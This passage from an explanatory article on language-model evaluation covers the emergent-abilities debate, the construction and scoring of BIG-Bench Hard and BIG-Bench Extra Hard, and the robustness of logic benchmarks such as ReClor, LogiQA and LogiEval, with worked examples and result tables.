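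Their general version starts from the loss, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose this loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α with α negative and c a constant. For an answer of L tokens, the expected accuracy is then roughly

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-\left(\tfrac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}$$

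The curve is smooth, but for large L it stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them, the improvement was gradual. With more test items, they found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance.

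For BIG-bench as a whole, they used a measure of suddenness from the benchmark itself. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores of a family's models from smallest to largest. The emergence score is

$$\frac{\pm\,(\max y_i - \min y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does. Scores of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 40 give about 24, because one step accounts for most of the rise. Scores of 2, 12, 21, 31 and 40 cover the same range in even steps and give only 4.

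High values appeared under at most five of the 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use these two metrics, because if most do, most examples of any pattern will appear under them.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric could explain the jumps. On six tasks with a jump, they found that the loss improved steadily even while accuracy stayed near chance, which fits the later argument. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares runs of words in the answer with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU is itself far from smooth. It multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three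 and four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no run of four.

### Replies to the metric argument

Multiple-choice tasks are harder to explain in this way, because the answer is a single choice rather than a long string. For these, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this metric.

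Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives 25% to each has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that gives 90% to one option at random and splits the rest equally averages about 1.31. Both are guessing, but the first has the better (lower) score. A smooth fall towards 0.75 may therefore show only that larger models guess less confidently.

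Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size. On eight of 12 datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, including the exam questions of MMLU and the maths problems of GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured performance on MMLU with the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

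This is good evidence that later progress can't always be predicted from poor scores. It is weaker evidence of a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually once the models had passed the threshold. The datasets also didn't include BIG-bench, and a loss of 2.2 can mean something different for models trained on other text.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different counterexample, an artificial retrieval problem that a model can solve only with a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric cannot remove that limit. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out such cases, since they claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were produced by the analysis.

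A later study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), examines why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. If the correct option rises from 20% to 30% while one wrong option rises from 15% to 35%, the model gets the question wrong even though it has become more confident in the right answer. A forecast must therefore predict the probability of every option.

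The metric argument explains jumps on long written answers well, but thresholds in multiple-choice scores less well, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The choice of metric also depends on the purpose. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a jump in exact matches is a real gain for them, even if the underlying probabilities changed gradually.

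### Predicting BIG-bench scores

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested whether past BIG-bench results can predict new ones, which would be difficult if gains with scale were truly unpredictable. Using 56,143 results from six model families, they trained and tested a small neural network that predicts a score from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. When the results were split at random between training and testing, the predictions explained more than 95% of the variance in scores. The figure was only slightly lower for tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent (94%) than for the others (95%).

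A random split makes the problem easy, because the training data may include a model's scores with one example and with three, so the network only has to fill in the score with two. Ye and colleagues also held out every result for certain combinations of model family and task, and the explained variance fell to 86%. A developer who has run a new family on some tasks and wants to estimate the rest faces the same problem. The network often predicted scores that were too high, including jumps that never happened. It did well on some emergent tasks because its training data included the same jump in other models, which doesn't help predict a jump that no model has yet made.

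In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) set a harder test by predicting the scores of strong models from those of weak ones. They collected results on standard benchmarks for 77 open models and reduced them to three numbers per model, which captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a weighted sum of these numbers to the score on a new task.

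Ruan and colleagues applied the method to four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and questions in Persian. Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance well, and much better than curves based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their predictions in May 2024, checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that they were still accurate.

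They suggest that many jumps looked abrupt because earlier graphs had too few points. With five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. But their method needs some models that already score slightly above chance. It also needs each model's results on other benchmarks, so on its own it can't predict how a model that nobody has trained yet will score.

### How BIG-Bench Hard was built

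Suzgun and colleagues built BBH in 2022 from the tasks that remained difficult. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, in their study of invalid reasoning, they removed BIG-bench tasks that met any of these conditions:

- The task had more than three subtasks.
- It had fewer than 103 examples.
- It had no score from human raters.
- Its metric was neither multiple choice nor exact match.
- The best reported model beat the average human rater.

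The 23 remaining tasks have up to about 250 questions each. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) describes roughly half as language tasks, which need some understanding of meaning (e.g. movie recommendation), and half as algorithmic tasks, which a short program could solve (e.g. Boolean expressions).

The rule on metrics made marking simple, but it kept the two kinds of scoring that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blame for apparent jumps. The rule on human raters guaranteed that models would start below the average person on every task, much as BOSS's selection rules guaranteed large drops.

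BBH is therefore a poor summary of BIG-bench as a whole. Ye and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks that could predict a model's scores on the other tasks. Sixteen tasks chosen at random were about as informative as BBH, and so were eight well-chosen ones. Scores predicted from BBH ranked two models in the wrong order. They note that BBH's creators aimed instead to collect the hardest tasks.

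### Chain of thought against the human raters

With the original BIG-bench prompts, models had to answer straight away. For BBH, Suzgun and colleagues wrote three solved examples per task, each with a chain of thought. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) repeats their main result. With these prompts, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex did so on 17.

| | Tasks above the average human rater |
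|---|---|
| Best reported model when BBH was selected | 0 of 23 |
| PaLM with chain of thought | 10 of 23 |
| Codex with chain of thought | 17 of 23 |

Many of the earlier failures therefore occurred because models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The BBH tasks navigate, multistep arithmetic and web of lies (deciding who tells the truth from a chain of claims) were all on Wei and colleagues' list of tasks on which no model beat chance. Each needs several steps, and a model that must answer immediately cannot write down the intermediate results. In the Boolean example, a chain of thought lets the model record that "not not True" is True before applying the last "not".

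Not all of the improvement came from the reasoning. The new prompts also used different examples, which can change a score by itself. Codex was not among the model families in the BIG-bench results that Ye and colleagues collected, so its 17 tasks may partly reflect a better model. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results and found that Codex improved greatly on algorithmic tasks but only modestly on language tasks, and got worse on some of these. The reasoning in the examples didn't even have to be valid, as the section on few-shot evaluation described.

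### Guessing, shortcuts and saturation

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, identify several weaknesses in BBH. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five options. Random guessing scores 50% on the eight and at least 20% on the five. Even if it scored nothing on the other ten, its average over all 23 tasks would be

$$\frac{8 \times 50\% + 5 \times 20\%}{23} \approx 22\%$$

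Some tasks also have shortcuts. In geometric shapes, whenever the instructions contain three L commands, the answer is "triangle". A model can get these items right by counting a letter, without working out where any line goes. The rule would fail on a triangle with one side drawn in two parts:

> M 0,0 L 2,0 L 4,0 L 2,3 L 0,0

This path has four L commands but produces the same triangle as before. BBH accuracy can't show whether a model traces the lines or counts the commands, since both methods give the right answer on BBH questions. Kazemi and colleagues report that the shortcut exists but don't report that any particular model used it.

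The questions are also short, at about 700 characters on average, and usually need only a few steps of reasoning, because contributors wrote them to challenge the models of 2022. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and developers had stopped reporting BBH results for new models. Better reasoning is probably the main cause of the high scores, but shortcuts and remembered answers could also have contributed, and the total score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Kazemi and colleagues responded by replacing all 23 tasks with harder ones.

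## BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is a 2025 benchmark from Google DeepMind that replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) with a harder one. Each new task tests a skill similar to the original's, such as many-step deduction, tracking objects through a long text, or learning a new rule from examples. Kazemi and colleagues built it because the best models had passed 90% on BBH, which left little room to tell them apart.

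The full test has 4,520 questions, 200 for every task except one on ambiguous pronouns, which has 120. A smaller version has 20 questions per task. Guessing scores much lower than on BBH, where it would get at least 22%. Wizwand's *Reasoning on BigBench Extra Hard*, a web page that collects scores, lists 8.83% for random guessing and 13.1% for always giving the most common answer.

### Making the tasks harder

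Kazemi and colleagues tested each draft task on two reference models from Google: a general-purpose model and a *reasoning model*, which has had extra training to write a long chain of thought before it answers. If either model scored 70% or more, they made the task harder and tested it again.

Simply making a task longer did not always work. For the Boolean-expressions task, Kazemi and colleagues first tried much longer expressions than those in BBH, but these were still easy. The expressions are also valid code in the programming language Python, and the model evaluated them as it would evaluate Python. They therefore mixed in facts written in words, which gives expressions like this one:

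> not ( ( Rome is the capital of Italy ) and ( not True ) )

The statement about Rome is true and "not True" is False, so joining them with "and" gives False. The outer "not" then makes the whole expression True. Python can't run this line. The model has to judge the facts and follow the brackets, and a mistake in either can make the answer wrong. Making a task longer makes it harder only when the model has no reliable procedure for it.

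Other tasks go against habit. One BBEH task replaces the alphabetical word sorting in BBH with sorting by an altered alphabet. For example, if "b" comes after "z" and the other letters keep their usual order, the words "banana", "crab", "cherry" and "crane" should be sorted as "cherry", "crane", "crab", "banana".

1. "Banana" starts with what is now the last letter, so it goes to the end.
2. The other three words start with "c". In second place, "h" still comes before "r", so "cherry" goes first.
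3. "Crab" and "crane" differ only from the fourth letter. "N" now comes before "b", so "crane" goes before "crab".

The correct order is cherry, crane, crab, banana. A model that moves "banana" to the end but otherwise uses the usual alphabet will wrongly put "crab" before "crane". This is a small concept shift, because the words are ordinary but the right answer for them has changed. Sorted lists are common in training data, and almost all of them use the normal alphabet, so training favours the wrong order here.

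### One score for 23 tasks

The main score is an *adjusted harmonic mean* of the accuracies on the tasks. If a₁ to aₙ are the accuracies in per cent, it is

$$H = \frac{n}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{a_i + 1}}$$

The 1 is there because an ordinary harmonic mean is zero whenever any accuracy is zero. For example, suppose two models both average 50% across two tasks. The model that scores 50% on both gets 2 / (1/51 + 1/51) = 51, while the model that scores 99% and 1% gets 2 / (1/100 + 1/2), which is about 4.

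This suits a test of general reasoning, since a model can't make up for a skill it lacks by doing very well on other tasks. But the effect is extreme, as the table shows for hypothetical models that get everything right on most of the 23 tasks and everything wrong on the rest.

| Tasks at 100% | Tasks at 0% | Average over tasks | Adjusted harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 100% | 101 |
| 22 | 1 | 95.7% | 18.9 |
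| 21 | 2 | 91.3% | 10.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 87.0% | 7.2 |

A handful of answers can also change the score a lot. Suppose a model has a score of 9.8 and gets nothing right on one task. If it answers two of that task's 200 questions correctly, its score rises to 12.5, while its plain average rises by 0.04 percentage points. On the smaller version, a single correct answer on such a task would raise the score from 9.8 to 15.2. Small differences between low harmonic means are therefore weak evidence of which model reasons better, and the plain average is safer to use on the smaller version.

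### The first results

| Model | Adjusted harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best general-purpose model | 9.8 | 23.9% |
| o3-mini (high), the best reasoning model | 44.8 | 54.2% |

The word "high" refers to how much reasoning OpenAI's o3-mini was set to do. The model scored more than four times as high as Gemini 2.0 Flash on the harmonic mean, but only a little over twice as high on the plain average. Most of the difference between these two ratios comes from Gemini's weakest tasks.

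DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, beat every general-purpose model on the plain average but lost to two of them on the harmonic mean. That is possible only if R1 did badly enough on some tasks to outweigh its better results on the others. Those weak results might matter when choosing a model for mixed work, but for one kind of problem, the score on the closest task is a better guide than either average.

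Kazemi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model task by task. Reasoning models gained most on counting and planning, and little on humour, sarcasm and judgements about causes. This makes sense because a model that counts objects can write down a running total and check it, whereas there are no obvious steps for picking the funniest caption for a cartoon. The answers are also less clear-cut. People may disagree about a joke, and if the answer key records the taste of one group of readers, better reasoning can't bring a model to 100%.

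### Answers that never arrive

A BBEH question can require pages of reasoning, and testers limit how much a model may write. If the model reaches the limit before answering, the question counts as wrong, just as if the model had reasoned badly.

*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), a study of how models represent their reasoning internally, tested five open models on BBEH and recorded how often the marking program could not extract an answer. The fourth column below is the accuracy divided by the share of replies with a readable answer.

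| Model | Accuracy | No readable answer | Accuracy on readable answers | Right at least once in eight tries | Adjusted harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 42.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21.2% | 31.3% | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 34.9% | 26.4% | 23.7% | 5.5 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 49.6% | 40.1% | 23.1% | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 45.8% | 20.8% | 4.0 |

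Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B have almost the same accuracy, for very different reasons. Llama nearly always answers and is right about a fifth of the time. GPT-OSS gives a readable answer to only 42% of questions, but nearly half of those answers are right. Its overall accuracy of 19.1% is therefore a poor measure of how well it reasons. It might not do as well on the remaining questions, though, because a model is more likely to finish the easy ones.

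GPT-OSS's missing answers are most likely due to it running out of room. Its median reply was 19,316 characters long, compared with 2,091 for Llama 3.3 70B. Seven more tries raised the share of questions it got right at least once by less than two percentage points, so it was failing on the same questions each time, as we would expect if those questions always needed more space than it had. Llama 3.1 8B's replies were as short as those of the larger Llama, so many of its missing answers probably come from ignoring the answer format. Its rise from 7.9% to 21.0% over eight tries could be largely due to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

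Cut-offs may also explain results like DeepSeek R1's. In the table, Skywork-OR1 and Llama 3.3 70B have equal accuracy, but Skywork-OR1 has a much lower harmonic mean. Cut-offs remove the most answers from the tasks that need the most writing, and if a few of those tasks drop to nearly zero, the harmonic mean falls sharply. It is less certain that this happened to R1 in 2025, since a model can also score near zero because it can't do a task.

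Long questions cause a similar problem for small models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, counts BBEH questions as wrong if they don't fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The developers also limited the text each model processed to what would fit on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. This is fair for a model that has to run on such a card, but the resulting score depends on memory limits as well as reasoning, and it isn't comparable with a score from a larger machine.

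A missing answer is a failure for the user whatever the cause, but a tester who wants to measure reasoning should report the length limit and the share of missing answers with the score.

### Difficulty tuned to two models

Kazemi and colleagues kept revising tasks until two particular models did badly, so BBEH may be harder for those and related models than for others. The selection is milder than in AdvGLUE, though, because it applied to whole tasks instead of individual items and allowed scores of up to 70%.

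In the initial results, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first among the general-purpose models even though it belongs to the same family as the reference models, so any penalty for the family was too small to keep it out of first place. The effect on reasoning models is less clear. One of Google's own reasoning models had served as a reference, and the best score went to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that had no part in the tuning. Part of o3-mini's lead over Google's reasoning models of the time could come from this difference.

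The tuning also means that low scores in 2025 were partly by design, as they were with BOSS and BBH. The scores don't measure how often a model would fail on reasoning problems not chosen for their difficulty.

### Scores in 2026

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives BBEH scores for several sizes of Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of open models. The scores are plain averages, so the comparable 2025 figure is o3-mini's average of 54.2%, not its harmonic mean of 44.8.

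| Model | Parameters | BBEH, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, without a thinking mode | 27 billion | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, 3.8 billion in use at a time | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74.4% |

(The figures for E2B and E4B leave out some stored tables that the models only look things up in.)

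Gemma 4 31B scored 20 points higher than the best model of early 2025. Its average is above the 70% limit that both reference models had to stay under on every task. The 12-billion-parameter version's score was 1.2 points away from o3-mini's. That gap could be chance, because with 4,520 questions each of these two scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Some of the rise from 19.3% to 74.4% between the two large Gemma models comes from reasoning rather than the new generation. Google DeepMind's summary page for Gemma 4 labels the Gemma 3 result "no think", while the Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In 2025, reasoning helped most with counting and planning. The Gemma 4 models can also take in at least 128,000 tokens, so long questions should cause them little trouble.

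Memorised answers probably had little or no effect on the scores. Gemma 4's pretraining data ends in January 2025, just before BBEH came out, and the developers say they filtered benchmark questions from their data. Later stages of training may have used newer material. The company that tested these models also made the benchmark, so scores from outside testers would be useful too.

BBEH isn't saturated for models of this size. Scores in the Gemma 4 family span more than 50 points, and the two largest models are nearly ten points apart. It's harder to tell whether the strongest commercial models have saturated it, because developers rarely report their BBEH scores. In May 2026, the benchmark tracker LLM Stats listed only nine scores, and Gemma 4 31B's was the highest. Yet the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* places that model 43rd as of June 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by people's blind preferences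 between answers. Arena doesn't measure reasoning directly, but many of the models ranked above Gemma would probably beat its 74% on BBEH, and the best may be close to the ceiling.

That ceiling may also be lower than 100%. If scores on three tasks stayed at 30% because people disagree about the answers, a model that scored 100% on the other 20 would average about 91%.

### Testing whether training carries over

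Researchers also use BBEH to test whether training on one set of problems helps with others. BIG-bench has no familiar version of a task to compare with an unfamiliar one. Training studies avoid this problem by testing the same model on the same questions before and after training, and the researchers know exactly what training they added.

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, trained a model on puzzles that another language model had invented. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords and had it write small programs that each generate endless versions of a puzzle and check proposed answers. One program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path with the lowest total from one corner to the opposite one. They kept the 418 of about 800 programs that passed quality checks, and used 16,000 of the resulting puzzles to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model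 with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model received a reward when its answer was correct and in the required format.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, no examples in the prompt | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BBEH | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

He and colleagues describe the BBEH result as a 27% relative improvement, which is 3.1 points in absolute terms, a third of the gain on BBH. The improvement is probably too large to be chance on a test of this length, but the model started below the 13.1% it could have got by always giving the most common answer, and finished only 1.2 points above it. It could have gained this much by producing more readable answers or guessing better, without reasoning any better. He and colleagues tried to limit the gain from readability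 by starting from a model that already followed instructions. The gains in mathematics also suggest that the model learned more than an answer format.

The training puzzles had some connection to BBEH. He and colleagues got some of the keywords by showing a language model one problem from each BBH task, and every BBEH task descends from a BBH task. They consider leakage unlikely because each keyword is only one or two words long. Their argument addresses copied questions, but the puzzles may still resemble BBEH more closely than a random collection would. Contamination of the original model is less of a concern because Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before BBEH existed.

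The comparison with a rival method is weaker. A model of the same size trained on SynLogic, a set of hand-programmed puzzles, scored 8.0% on BBEH, slightly below random guessing. He and colleagues took this figure from SynLogic's developers instead of running the model themselves. They also found that these developers had scored the original Qwen model too low on BBH because their program failed to extract some of its answers. If something similar happened on BBEH, the gap between the two methods is smaller than it looks.

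BBEH can also help show whether a model has kept its general abilities after specialising. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B on questions and answers in chemistry, physics and several languages, without worked reasoning. Each specialist then wrote its own reasoning for such questions. Tu and colleagues kept the reasoning that reached the right answer and trained new "student" models on it.

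The students inherited the specialists' strengths and weaknesses. Across 27 evaluations, the specialists' balance between special and general skills had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their students' balance. Specialists that stayed closer to the original model kept more of their general ability, as did their students, but they were somewhat weaker in the special subject.

Tu and colleagues report BBEH as an adjusted harmonic mean, which is a risky choice for models this small. The five open models in the earlier table scored between 3.1 and 8.7 on it. If a model scored 5.0, two correct answers on a task where it previously had none would raise its score to 5.6, an apparent improvement of 12%. A plain average, or the accuracies on the individual tasks, would show more reliably what a model had lost or kept.

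## Logic benchmarks and altered puzzles

Logic problems suit robustness tests because a question can contain everything needed to answer it. Suppose a museum's flag is up whenever the museum is open, and the flag is down. The museum must then be closed. A tester can replace the museum with a bakery, swap the two sentences or add a longer chain of rules, and the same reasoning still works. If a model solves the museum version but fails the bakery version, the failure can't be due to a gap in its knowledge.

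This argument applies only to questions that depend on logic alone, and the best-known logic benchmarks don't fully meet that condition.

### Exam questions, single rules and generated puzzles

ReClor and LogiQA, both from 2020, use multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. ReClor has 6,138 questions from the GMAT and LSAT, admission tests for business and law schools. *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes LogiQA as having 8,678 questions from China's civil-service exams, translated into English by experts. LogiQA 2.0 has 15,708 questions.

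Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, give an example from ReClor with two premises: people with no keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and people who can't use a computer can't write their essays with a word processor. The correct option is that anyone who can write their essays with a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills.

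That question needs only logic, but many others also need common sense. *DivLogicEval* (2025) points out that a higher score on these exams could come from either logic or common sense, and proposes using counterintuitive statements that common sense can't help with. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite *DivLogicEval*'s finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

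The answer options can also contain clues. ReClor's test set has an "easy" part that models can solve without the passage or the question, according to *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024). Models may succeed in this way because they have memorised the answers. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested this explanation on multiple-choice questions by printing the correct option four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer. Memorisation of the letter did not explain the models' success.

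*LogicBench* (2024) isolates logic by using one pattern of reasoning per item. It covers 25 patterns, including the one in the museum example, modus tollens:

$$((p \to q) \land \neg q) \vdash \neg p$$

The test uses logical rules such as "if p implies q, and q is false, then p is false". GPT-3.5 wrote sentences to stand for p and q, templates combined them, and GPT-3.5 turned the result into a short story. One version of the test has yes-or-no questions, which can ask whether a conclusion or its opposite follows from the story. The museum example implies that the museum is closed, but not that it is open. GPT-4, ChatGPT and the other models tested had particular trouble with negation.

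Generated puzzles go further, because a program writes the problem, solves it and can produce any number of variations.

### Old and new exam questions in 2023

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models on familiar and newly released questions, with a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, as a baseline.

| Test | Questions | RoBERTa | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Average person |
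|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 500 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 87.2% | 63% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 1,572 | 48.8% | 52.4% | 72.3% | 86% |
| Civil-service questions from 2022 | 1,354 | 33.2% | 38.4% | 58.5% | 83% |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 23.1% | 20.4% | 33.5% | 56% |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT each scored about 14 points lower on the 2022 questions than on LogiQA 2.0, while people scored three points lower. RoBERTa's score fell even more, by nearly 16 points, although it came out before LogiQA existed, so its pretraining can't have included the benchmark. The new questions probably differ from the old ones in some way that troubles models more than people. The GPT models' training data may also have included the older questions, which could explain part of their drop, but these figures aren't enough to tell how much.

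AR-LSAT scores are harder to compare with the others because the questions are puzzles about ordering, grouping and assigning things, have five options instead of four, and were also harder for people.

### Shuffled options and "none of the others"

Bao and colleagues altered the questions by shuffling the options, replacing the correct option with "none of the other options is correct", or doing both. The table shows the results on ReClor, where guessing would score 25%. AMR-LDA is a smaller model they trained on ReClor.

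| Model | Original | Shuffled | Replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0% | 57.3% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| AMR-LDA | 81.2% | 81.2% | 33.6% | 33.6% |

Shuffling the answer options hardly affected accuracy, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised the letters of the correct answers. AMR-LDA scores each option separately, so their order can't affect its results. Replacing the correct option greatly reduced accuracy, and Bao and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust logical reasoning.

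However, the altered questions have their own problems. Exam questions often require the *best* option, such as the one that most weakens an argument. When that option is gone, another may still weaken the argument a little, so "none of the other options is correct" is no longer clearly right. The prompt was also confusing, because it allowed the model to say there was no correct answer but required it to return only a letter.

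The new option, "none of the others", is also correct in every altered question, so a model that always picks it would score 100%. Some models seem to learn to do this. Bao and colleagues trained Alpaca, a small open model, on LogiQA 2.0 with half of the questions altered. It scored 76.9% on questions with a replaced answer and 35.4% on the originals. A better test would include questions where "none of the others" is wrong.

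A similar clue may explain their best result. When they added logically equivalent restatements to the passage and the options, GPT-4's score on questions with both changes rose from 13.1% to 87.7%, slightly above its score on the original questions. "None of the other options is correct" is hard to restate, so it may have stood out as the only option without a restatement.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same replacement in MMLU's general-knowledge exams, after removing unsuitable questions. The average performance drop rate (PDR) was 57%, but varied greatly between models.

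| Model | Original | Replaced | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 9% | 86% |

GPT-3.5's score of 9% is far below chance, so it was avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid it from real exams, where "none of the others" is often present but rarely correct. The scores of the two reasoning models at the top of the table fell much less than GPT-3.5's. Because PDR doesn't adjust for guessing, Llama 2 looks about as robust as o3-mini, even though Llama 2's score on the altered questions is close to chance.

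### LogiEval and wrong answer keys

By 2025, the best models did so well on ReClor and LogiQA that researchers wanted a broader benchmark. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built LogiEval from 6,235 questions in English and Chinese from seven kinds of exam. They tested seven reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini. Overall scores ranged from 78.7% to 81.4%, but scores on individual formats varied much more.

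| Format | Questions | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (whether a conclusion follows) | 3,402 | 75.2% | 83.8% |
| Argument analysis | 1,354 | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Syllogism | 308 | 51.9% | 73.5% |
| Artificial language (decoding invented words) | 195 | 54.5% | 91.7% |

On argument analysis, the format closest to ReClor, six of the seven models beat the human average of 85.2%.

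Liu and colleagues also report that all seven models missed the same 18.3% of the questions, which is inconsistent with their table. Any question that every model missed is also an error for the best model in that question's format, and the best models' errors across all ten formats add up to at most about 14.5% of the questions.

Questions that every model misses may be hard, or their answer keys may be wrong. This matters most for LogiEval-Hard, a subset of 1,617 questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, usually got wrong in three attempts. If 3% of LogiEval's keys (187 questions) were wrong, nearly all of those questions could end up in the hard subset and make up 12% of it, because a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong.

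Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38.0% on LogiEval-Hard and only 28% on its entailment questions, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Errors in the answer key could contribute to such a low score, but so could the way the questions were selected, as with BERT on AdvGLUE.

Human results help to distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. Liu and colleagues compare models with people at several levels of difficulty. At one level, 63% of people chose the official answer and none of the seven models did. The key is probably right there, since most people agreed with it. But each comparison includes only seven model answers, apparently from seven models answering one question, which is too little evidence for their claim that models tend to fail on questions of medium difficulty.

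### A puzzle with two speakers

A program that generates a puzzle can also compute its answer, which largely removes the problem of wrong answer keys. In *knights and knaves* puzzles, each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the task is to work out who is which.

Suppose A says "B is a liar" and B says "We both tell the truth". Each speaker either always tells the truth or always lies, so there are four possibilities. A possibility fits if every truthful speaker's statement is true and every liar's statement is false.

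| A | B | "B is a liar" | "We both tell the truth" | "Exactly one of us tells the truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | False | True | False |
| Truthful | Liar | True | False | True |
| Liar | Truthful | False | False | True |
| Liar | Liar | True | False | False |

Only the second row fits A's and B's statements, so A is truthful and B lies. If B instead says "Exactly one of us tells the truth", as in the last column, the second row no longer fits, because B would be a liar making a true statement. The third row fits instead, so A lies and B is truthful.

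The two puzzles can be solved by the same method and have mostly the same wording, but their answers are reversed. A model that recalled the answer to the first puzzle would get both characters wrong in the second.

In general, number the characters from 1 to N. Let Bᵢ mean that character i tells the truth, and let Sᵢ be that character's statement. In a solution, the two are either both true or both false for each character:

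$$B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

### Memorising and reasoning

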